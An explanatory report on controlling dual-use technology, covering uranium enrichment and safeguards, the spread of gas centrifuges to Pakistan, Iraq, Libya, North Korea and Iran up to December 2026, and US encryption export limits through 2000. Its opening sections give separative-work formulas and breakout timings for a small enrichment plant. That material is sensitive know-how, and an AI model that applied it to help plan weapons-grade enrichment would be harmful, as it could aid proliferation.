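Enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent takes nearly all of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent or so that weapon designers prefer. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the others, leaving 7 in 140. Removing about 105 more leaves 7 in 35, which is 20 per cent. From there, the plant has to remove only about 27 more to leave 7 in about 8, which is roughly 90 per cent.

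Eurostat's *Glossary:Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) calls the separative work unit, or SWU, the standard measure of the effort required to separate the two forms of uranium. Course notes from MIT treat the total cost of enrichment as directly proportional to it. To calculate it, engineers first give each mixture a value that depends on *x*, the fraction of uranium-235:

*V(x) = (2x − 1) ln [x / (1 − x)]*

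The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets closer to either pure form. An enrichment plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted waste, called tails. The separative work is the gain in total value:

*S = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed)*

*P*, *T* and *F* are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms. The total uranium and the uranium-235 must each balance.

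A plant that starts with natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails needs about 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU to produce one kilogram at 90 per cent. The formula also matches the figure in WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Downblending*, which gives 200,000 SWU for a tonne of 93 per cent uranium with the same tails, or 200 SWU per kilogram.

A significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The table shows the work needed to make this amount at a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. It assumes that the later stages lose nothing, because the material they leave behind is reused as feed.

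| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at that level | Work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | about 6,060 kg | none | 13 months |
| 5% | 578 kg | 4,160 SWU (78%) | 3 months |
| 20% | 129 kg | 4,930 SWU (92%) | 1 month |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU (100%) | none |

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. A country that makes this fuel has already done more than three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium. It may never want to enrich further, but a stock of the fuel shortens the time it would need to produce weapons-grade material if it decided to.

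This makes the official thresholds for low-enriched uranium look lenient. The 578 kilograms in the table contain about 29 kilograms of uranium-235, well under half of the 75 kilograms that count as a significant quantity at that enrichment level. The standard goal is to detect a diversion within a year, but even this small plant could finish the enrichment in three months. A real country would be slower, because it would waste some material and need time to rearrange its equipment. Inspectors also visit enrichment plants much more often than once a year. But the time needed depends heavily on the plant's capacity. A plant with ten times the capacity would need about nine days starting from 5 per cent, so inspectors have to monitor capacity as well as the stock of uranium.

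### Why fissile material can be counted at all

Several physical facts make this bookkeeping possible, most importantly that a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. In a small lump of uranium or plutonium, too many neutrons escape through the surface before splitting another nucleus, and the chain reaction dies out. A better design can lower the minimum but can't eliminate it. Inspectors can therefore tolerate small errors, and the IAEA exempts gram quantities in scientific instruments without much risk.

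Fissile material usually comes from either enrichment or plutonium production, both of which normally begin with uranium. Inspectors and export officials therefore have a short list of plants and equipment to look for.

Enrichment plants were once so large that they would have been difficult to hide. The works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, also used huge amounts of electricity. Barnard and colleagues thought that enrichment would probably always look like this, but added that it was "not a law of nature", and gas centrifuges later did the same work in much smaller buildings. Reactors are still hard to hide because they have to get rid of a great deal of heat.

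Inspectors can also measure the radiation that fissile material gives off. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a particular energy, so an inspector with a portable detector can estimate the enrichment of uranium in a closed container. Plutonium emits neutrons as well as gamma rays. These measurements work best at close range and with the owner's permission. Detectors at a border may miss highly enriched uranium because it is only weakly radioactive and a smuggler can shield it with a modest amount of lead.

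Civilian users also have little need for highly enriched uranium. Almost all power reactors run on low-enriched fuel, and the main uses for highly enriched uranium outside weapons are naval propulsion and some research reactors. That helps to explain why countries without nuclear weapons hold so little of it. Several countries have, however, separated plutonium from used fuel to reuse it in reactors. IPFM puts Japan's stock at 44.4 tonnes, more than 5,000 significant quantities. Japan has accepted full safeguards on all of it, but it could turn that plutonium into weapons much faster than a country that first had to build plants to produce fissile material.

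### The record so far

President Kennedy warned on 21 March 1963 that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to Realtime1960s, a history website. There were four at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China joined them in 1964, Israel very probably had a bomb by 1970, and India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so even a generous count gives seven by 1975. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) lists nine at the start of 2026. Pakistan and North Korea have joined those seven, and Russia has replaced the Soviet Union. South Africa also built a few bombs but dismantled them around 1990.

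Kennedy's numbers are a poor baseline for judging safeguards. He was describing what might happen if talks on a nuclear test ban failed, and a partial ban followed within months. He also spoke before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and many of the countries that caused concern may have decided against the bomb for reasons that had little to do with inspectors. The low number of nuclear-armed states is consistent with safeguards having worked, but it cannot show how much they contributed.

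The 1946 consultants' forecast is a better test of inspection itself. They thought the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless" if countries kept their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors. Countries did keep them, and only nine are nuclear-armed eighty years later, so the consultants were too pessimistic about the spread of weapons to new countries. They were more accurate about rivalry between the countries that already had the bomb. SIPRI estimates that the nine have about 12,187 nuclear weapons, and finds that all nine continued to strengthen their arsenals in 2025.

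Efforts to shrink the stock of fissile material have also stalled. In the 1990s the United States and Russia promised not to return some of their surplus to weapons, and they eliminated part of it. IPFM reports that the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025, and that Russia formally left the two countries' plutonium disposal agreement that October. India and Pakistan are still producing material for weapons, and Israel probably is too.

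Theft is a separate problem, because the IAEA designs safeguards to catch governments diverting material and leaves each country to guard its own stocks. The best-documented thefts followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He removed a little at a time, staying within the losses the plant allowed for in its accounts, and the police caught him by chance while arresting acquaintances of his for another theft. In 1994 German police seized about 360 grams of plutonium at Munich airport, and Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague.

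All of these amounts are far below a significant quantity, but the seizures do not show how much thieves have taken altogether, because in most of them the owners had not noticed anything was missing. In the most troubling older case, a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the mid-1960s. Some American officials suspected it had gone to Israel, but investigators never established whether anyone had stolen it or the plant had lost it in its waste and pipework.

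## Gas centrifuges and the states that got past the controls

Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite safeguards and export rules, Iraq and Libya tried to, and Iran has enriched uranium almost to the level that weapon designers prefer. All five countries built or tried to build gas centrifuges, which made enrichment much cheaper and much easier to hide. The centrifuge is the closest nuclear example of know-how weakening a control on an input.

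### A cheaper way to enrich uranium

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins very fast with uranium gas inside. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine does very little of the separation, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumped the gas through one porous barrier after another. Each barrier separated the two forms so slightly that a plant needed hundreds or thousands of large compressors.

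Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the idea to 1919. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up because nobody could yet make reliable bearings. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, helped solve the problem there. American intelligence agents met him after his release in 1956, and he later repeated the work at the University of Virginia, bringing much of the essential know-how across the Iron Curtain. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed their own centrifuges, and in 1971 their companies founded a joint firm, Urenco, to sell enrichment.

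According to Wood and colleagues, a diffusion plant used about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, while a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a catering business. An infrared camera therefore can't pick out a centrifuge plant by its heat, and the building can look like any other factory. Very little gas escapes, and inspectors could detect the traces from at most a few kilometres away, so in practice they need to know where to look.

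*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. That is a small fraction of what the plutonium plants in Livermore's 1967 estimate would cost today, though those plants would have supplied several bombs a year.

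Centrifuges also kept improving. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Urenco's early models each produced 1 SWU a year or less, while its best machines in 2004 produced close to 100. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,360 SWU, as calculated in the previous section. Doing that in a year would require more than 5,000 of the early machines or about 55 of the best ones.

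All this progress made enrichment cheaper and less visible. It did not reduce the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb or the separative work needed to produce it, because physics sets both. No advance of the same size has followed. Lasers could in principle enrich uranium in an even smaller space, but Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that an American company dropped its laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion of work on the technology. Centrifuges still dominated the market when he wrote.

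Governments could not simply ban the centrifuge, because it is also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. Wood and colleagues calculate that a plant big enough to supply one commercial reactor could instead produce highly enriched uranium for dozens of bombs a year, and could begin the switch within days. Buying enrichment abroad is usually cheaper, but a country that paid three times the market price to do its own would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of its nuclear power, so a government that says it wants a secure fuel supply may be telling the truth. For years the problem attracted little notice, because only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had centrifuges.

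### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan began working towards a bomb after losing a war with India in 1971, and India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added urgency. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working on Urenco's centrifuges in the Netherlands. He copied the designs and took them home. He used them, with help from his contacts in Europe, to build the plant that enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb.

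Urenco treated its designs as secret, but secrecy does little to stop someone who works there from taking them. Safeguards did not cover Khan's plant because Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The export lists of the 1970s dealt mainly with complete equipment made for nuclear use, and exporting countries lengthened them after realising what Pakistan was buying.

Other governments found out early. By 1979 the United States knew enough about the plant to cut off most of its aid to Pakistan. But Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and Washington wanted Pakistan's help against them. It soon resumed the aid and continued it through the 1980s, while Pakistan learned to make weapons-grade uranium. Pakistan openly tested its bombs in 1998. By the standard of early detection, the controls did fairly well. The United States had years to act but decided that other goals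 mattered more.

Pakistan took most of a decade to get from stolen centrifuge designs to weapons-grade uranium. Export controls and the difficulty of making the centrifuges work both slowed it down, but nobody can say how much time each added.

Khan then became a supplier himself. Wood and colleagues report that he sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, and offered them to Iraq, which suspected a trap and declined. The Sierra Club's *Dangerous Liaisons* recounts that in 2004 he confessed to supplying North Korea as well, and Pakistan put him under house arrest. He later retracted the confession. His business exposed a weakness in controls run by suppliers, which rely on everyone who can sell the technology agreeing not to. Each country that gets past the controls becomes another possible seller.

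### Iraq's return to the 1940s

After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. It put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend beams of charged uranium atoms and the lighter atoms bend more sharply. The Manhattan Project had used the method at Oak Ridge, but the United States abandoned it soon after the war because diffusion was far cheaper. American officials later declassified much of the information about it. Export controls largely omitted it because nobody expected a country to use it again.

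Lists of controlled equipment tend to cover the best current technology, so they can miss older, wasteful methods. A government that wants a bomb badly enough may accept the waste.

Iraq also started a centrifuge programme in 1987. According to Wood and colleagues, it floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped, and Iraq tested a machine based on an old Urenco design only days before the Gulf War began in January 1991. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash effort to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors, although that fuel was under safeguards. The war interrupted both efforts.

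Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but badly underestimated how much it was doing. They failed to detect its electromagnetic programme for most of a decade, and learned about it in 1991 from a defector and the inspections that Iraq had to accept after its defeat. That June, inspectors photographed trucks hurrying equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

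The controls probably delayed Iraq considerably. In the 1980s it had plenty of money and had chosen a method that the Americans had once used successfully, yet it produced only small amounts of slightly enriched uranium. Weak management was also a problem. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp names Libya as a clear case, and Iraq as a possible one, of a state held back by its own political and bureaucratic institutions.

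### Libya and North Korea

Libya bought centrifuge parts from Khan's network over several years, and inspectors later found that it had also bought a bomb design. Export controls missed most of this trade, but American and British intelligence had got inside the network. In October 2003 officials diverted a ship to Italy and seized thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In December Muammar Qaddafi announced that he was giving up the programme. The seizure can't have been the only reason, since he had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March.

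The United States took away most of Libya's equipment. Some of it went to Oak Ridge, including the centrifuge parts, according to a caption in the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age*. Libya had never got beyond small tests. It had the money and the blueprints but too few capable engineers, so its failure is stronger evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than for the effectiveness of export controls.

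North Korea tried both reactors and centrifuges, and its case shows that centrifuges are much harder to detect. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. Within months, the inspectors found from samples that it had understated its plutonium production. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its reactor and the plant that separated the plutonium, and inspectors watched both for eight years. The freeze is one of the longest delays that can credibly be attributed to nuclear monitoring, although the inspectors were able to stay because of the deal.

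The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. As late as July 2008, Wood and colleagues knew of traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents but of no evidence of an enrichment plant. In November 2010, North Korea invited American scientists to Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and showed them a hall that its engineers said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Inspectors had not found the centrifuges, though they had caught the false plutonium account within months.

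### Kemp's case against supply-side controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that technology controls can no longer prevent proliferation. He argues that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any goods that exporters could control. His evidence comes from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, once-secret American and British government studies, and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in the review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty built their enrichment plants without outside help.

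Kemp told MIT News that technology was once a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges. A country that builds its own centrifuges doesn't need a foreign seller, who might refuse or report it, and the finished plant is hard to find. If both points hold, controls on technology cannot prevent proliferation by themselves.

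Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never used them to make a bomb, and Kemp says that most countries with the capability also stopped short of making one. Lack of technology can't explain why. He concludes that these countries did not want the bomb enough, and that governments should pay more attention to the security fears and desire for status that make countries want one.

Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. Jenkins reports that he accepts that they force countries to develop the machine themselves and spend time on the problems that follow, and that they can keep the best machines out of reach. This concession matters to a government trying to prevent a bomb, because a country limited to early centrifuges needs thousands of them, and thousands are harder to build, run and hide than fifty-five.

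The count of thirteen is also weaker evidence about the dangerous cases than about the harmless ones. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all used foreign designs or help. Kemp could answer that they bought what was on offer because it was quicker, and would have managed without it. That may be right, but if buying was quicker, a control that blocks the purchase delays the buyer, and these buyers evidently thought the time saved was worth the risk of getting caught.

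Iran's experience suggests how long this may take. It received its first blueprints and parts in 1987 and began testing its first complete group of 164 centrifuges in April 2006. For about two of those nineteen years, it had suspended enrichment under diplomatic pressure. Even so, nineteen years is a long time for a machine supposedly within reach of nearly all states, especially since Iran had the plans. Running a plant full of centrifuges together is a very different achievement from getting one to work in a laboratory.

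The other benefit is exposure, because a foreign purchase creates orders, shipments and middlemen, any of which can lead an intelligence service to the buyer. This is how Pakistan and Libya were noticed. But if tighter export controls push a country into making everything at home, they slow it down and may also make it harder to detect, because there are fewer suppliers to watch. Kemp's argument is strongest on this point. The tradeoff between delay and detection gets worse the better the country's own industry is.

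### Why most countries did without the bomb

If dozens of countries could build a bomb and only nine have one, something besides technology must be holding the rest back. The usual explanations are security guarantees, sanctions, norms and military force. Their effects are hard to separate because the same country often faced several at once.

South Korea and Taiwan worked on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when they doubted that the United States would go on defending them. Both stopped under American pressure. The American security guarantee gave them less reason to want a bomb, and Washington could also threaten to withdraw the guarantee. But guarantees can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and France built bombs despite having American protection, and Sweden gave up its weapons programme even though it was neutral.

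Sanctions look less effective than they probably are. A country that abandons its weapons programme early because it expects to lose trade never appears in the record of sanctions, while one with little trade to lose, such as North Korea, carries on and counts as a failure. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian nuclear energy programme gives a country more of the skills for a bomb, but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier for outsiders to notice and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. If he is right, export controls and political pressure can complement each other, because a country that depends on foreign suppliers for its power stations is exposed to pressure from them.

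Kemp also gives some weight to norms. In its first resolution, the United Nations General Assembly called for abolishing nuclear weapons, and nearly every country has since promised not to build them. The evidence for this explanation is the hardest to assess, because a country with no use for a bomb gives up nothing by promising not to build one. Wood and colleagues note that many governments oppose nuclear weapons but resent a treaty that let five powers keep theirs. Some have taken up centrifuges partly in protest, and in Pakistan and Iran the machines became a source of national pride.

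Jenkins thinks the treaty has worked because its members feel safer inside it. He counts only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. His count must leave out North Korea, which joined, cheated, left and built a bomb. Even with North Korea added, the list is short for a treaty with about 190 members.

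Military force has a mixed record. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not replace it. The raid on Iraq's reactor in 1981 removed one route to a bomb, but Iraq then put more effort into routes that were easier to hide, and only the war and inspections of 1991 ended the programme. Force can also make other governments less willing to disarm. Qaddafi gave up his programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of a Western air campaign. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its bombs.

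Most countries never seriously tried to build a nuclear bomb, probably for political reasons. Controls mattered more for the few that did. They slowed the work and sometimes gave other governments a chance to discover it and apply pressure, but they could not make those governments act, as Pakistan showed.

### Iran up to December 2026

All of these influences have acted on Iran, often at the same time. Outsiders revealed its enrichment programme in August 2002, after more than fifteen years of secret work. Years of sanctions and negotiation led to a deal in 2015, under which Iran kept its enrichment below 4 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium small. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, and it is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons to have done so.

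The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little more than ten significant quantities. The Express Tribune (2026) reports an IAEA calculation that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. By the formula in the previous section, uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 98 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, and the small plant in that section's example could finish enough for one bomb in about eight days.

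Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days that June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants, except perhaps one. Iran had declared a new plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether there is nuclear material inside.

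The uranium itself probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In March 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that much of it was believed to be in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency had prewar records of material stored in those tunnels, but after the war it could only watch the entrance through commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic.

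Inspectors did return for a while. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and in November Grossi told the IAEA board that inspectors had visited many of the sites that the bombing had not damaged. They did not get into the damaged ones. On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking for a full account of the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

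The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and all inspections stopped. Inspectors have since visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, in June and September. In June Grossi told the IAEA board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites. The agency can no longer confirm where that material has been, and would have to rebuild its account from new measurements. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make them.

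That month, Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war. AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026) reports that American officials said Iran had agreed to dilute its enriched uranium, but that the two countries still had to discuss how to handle the stock. Grossi said Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

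The promised settlement has not followed. *Vice President Vance leads quiet push for new US-Iran deal* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that by early November Vance was working through Qatari and Pakistani mediators for a new ceasefire and a return to nuclear talks. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. The Associated Press reports that Iran also worried about the confidentiality of what inspectors learn, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

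The bombing probably delayed Iran more than any export control had, since it wrecked plants that took decades to build. But it left the enriched uranium in Iran and the IAEA unable to monitor it. Before the attacks, inspectors knew almost to the kilogram how much there was. A hidden plant would now need to do only the last 2 per cent of the enrichment work, and a small centrifuge plant is about the hardest nuclear facility to find. The attacks may also have made Iran's leaders want a bomb more, although there is no public proof that they have decided to build one.

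In December the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reported new American doubts about the negotiations. By then, inspectors had not checked Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium for almost eighteen months.

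## Encryption export limits, from key lengths to the 2000 reversal

Encryption has no input like uranium that a government could withhold, so the United States tried to control encryption products through export licences. For decades the licences caused little trouble, because governments were almost the only customers for serious encryption. In the 1990s businesses and ordinary computer users began to want it too, and in January 2000 the United States dropped most of the controls.

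### How the licences worked

American law put encryption on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the applications. It had an interest in the outcome, because a good cipher with a long key would stop it from reading the messages it intercepted.

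The Commerce Department, which handles goods with both civilian and military uses, had rules that were much more favorable to exporters. According to the National Research Council, it had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider foreign availability, meaning how easily buyers could get an equivalent product from countries outside the control. Exporters could also challenge its decisions in court. None of this applied to munitions, which the State Department handled. It could take as long as it liked, refuse because an export was against the national interest, and ignore foreign availability.

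A munitions licence normally also had to name the customer. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that manufacturers often sell through several layers of resellers and may never learn who the final buyer is. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both worked at the computer company Sun Microsystems, so they were not neutral. They also explain that officials could not simply separate military from civilian encryption by strength, as a government might allow rifles but not artillery, because a cipher good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is good enough to protect a top-secret message.

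Officials still based export limits on the strength of the encryption. In 1992 they agreed with the software industry that a mass-market program could go through the Commerce Department if it used either of two approved ciphers with 40-bit keys. The Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Products built only for banking could have keys of any length, and the State Department usually let American companies send stronger products to their own foreign branches. It refused most other applications. It even controlled products that contained no encryption but had an interface for customers to add it.

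The 40-bit limit probably pleased neither side. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month, which made such keys useless for protecting personnel records. But even weak encryption hindered the NSA if enough people used it, because the agency's equipment had only a fraction of a second to pick out the messages worth recording, too little time to break each one first.

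### What each extra bit buys

The time needed to try every key is

*t = 2ⁿ / r*

where *n* is the key length in bits and *r* is the number of keys the searcher can try each second.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to show how little protection 56-bit keys gave. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed and the federal government had adopted in 1977, used keys of that length. IBM's original version had 128-bit keys, and the shorter ones had made people suspicious of the NSA, which had advised on the design. In the late 1990s officials still maintained that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months.

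EFF's machine was a personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. It cost less than $250,000, took less than a year to build, and tried about 90 billion keys a second. (EFF announced more than 88 billion, and Rambus' *DES Key Search* gives more than 92 billion.) In July 1998 it found a 56-bit key in a public contest after 56 hours. This was faster than average, because the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys, and an average search covers half. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that the following January the machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers, together over the Internet, found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

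At 90 billion keys a second, trying every key takes this long:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

More money helps only against the shorter keys. A government that spent $250 billion on a million of these machines could try every 64-bit key in under four minutes, but it would still need about 10¹⁴ years for 128 bits. Even if computer speed doubled every eighteen months, it would take 108 years before a single $250,000 machine could search 128-bit keys in nine days.

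To satisfy both sides, a legal limit had to allow keys too long for a criminal or a business rival to break, but short enough for the NSA to break. In 1998 that range lay somewhere above 56 bits, and it moved upwards as computers became cheaper. Export limits on fast computers had the same problem in these years. Customers had no reason to stay within the range, because a 128-bit key adds almost no burden for the user. A programmer can choose a stronger key by changing a number, while a country has to pay for every extra kilogram of enriched uranium.

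### Public-key cryptography and the attempt to control research

Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in cryptography. In older ciphers the sender and receiver use the same key, so they have to exchange it in secret before they can communicate. In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this, public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Because this method is slow, programs mostly use it to agree on an ordinary key, which then protects the rest of the conversation. A customer and an online shop can therefore communicate securely without having met.

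The NSA tried to slow this research down. An employee, acting unofficially, warned an engineers' association that a talk on work by Hellman and others at Stanford might break the export laws. The speakers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. The agency also had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the order was later lifted. According to Diffie and Landau, the agency hoped for legal powers like the "born secret" doctrine for nuclear weapon data. It got a voluntary scheme under which researchers could send it their papers before publication. The National Research Council found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes since the scheme began in 1980.

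So the mathematics was public well before most people had a use for it. The government could still affect which products companies built, and from then on it did so mainly through export licences.

### PGP and the argument over speech

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. People put it on American Internet sites, and copies soon turned up abroad. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston recount in *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), a history published by a think tank that favours strong encryption.

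The government dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect it did so partly because MIT Press had published a book of PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a computer file. Nobody prosecuted MIT Press. A conviction would have done little to contain PGP, because anyone abroad with one copy could make any number of others, as is also true of a trained AI model's weights.

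The State Department had already made an odd distinction between paper and disks. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book. The department allowed the book and restricted the disk. EFF faced the same distinction in 1998 and published the design of its code-breaking machine only on paper, because putting it on the Internet might have been a crime.

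Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. He challenged the licence rules, arguing that making him get permission first violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a federal court in California agreed that source code was speech and that the rules were unconstitutional, and an appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one in May 1999.

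The two judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline, and no judge to check their refusals. They did not rule out all restrictions on encryption. The third judge thought source code was mainly a tool. He argued that most people used it to protect their messages, not to express anything.

Bernstein's victory lasted only until September 1999, when the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 it sent the case back to the original three judges to consider in light of new export rules, and in February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. That April, in a case brought by a law professor named Junger, another appeals court held that source code was protected speech but left open whether national security might outweigh that protection. The Supreme Court never decided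 the question.

### Clipper and key recovery

While defending the export rules, the government also looked for strong encryption that it could still read. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, and officials feared that a mass market in such telephones would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two government bodies would each hold part of a spare key to every chip and release the parts to investigators with legal authority.

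The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although almost every written comment it received opposed the idea. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw that could shut the government out of its own system. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few others adopted it. The scheme could work only if people chose it, and Americans could legally buy encryption to which the government held no key.

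Officials then offered to let software makers sell stronger products abroad if private companies, instead of the government, held the spare keys. An offer in 1995 covered keys of up to 64 bits. From the start of 1997, companies could export products with any key length if they had spare keys. They could also export 56-bit products without spare keys for two years if they promised to develop a "key recovery" system in that time.

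This plan depended on other countries joining, since foreign customers could otherwise buy from suppliers whose products had no spare key. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it. The same year almost a dozen cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze and Diffie, concluded that spare-key systems would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption. The government dropped the requirement in September 1998, before the two years were up.

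### From the 1996 order to the rules of January 2000

President Clinton had signed Executive Order 13026 on 15 November 1996, moving export control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Industry had wanted this move, but the order also suspended Commerce's usual duty to consider foreign availability. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) quotes Clinton as declaring that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. The Justice Department got a vote on encryption exports, and State Department staff moved to Commerce with the work.

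In September 1998 the government allowed exports of 56-bit products to nearly all countries after a single review. It also let insurers, health organisations and online merchants use longer keys. Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late". EFF had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier, and customers had come to expect 128 bits.

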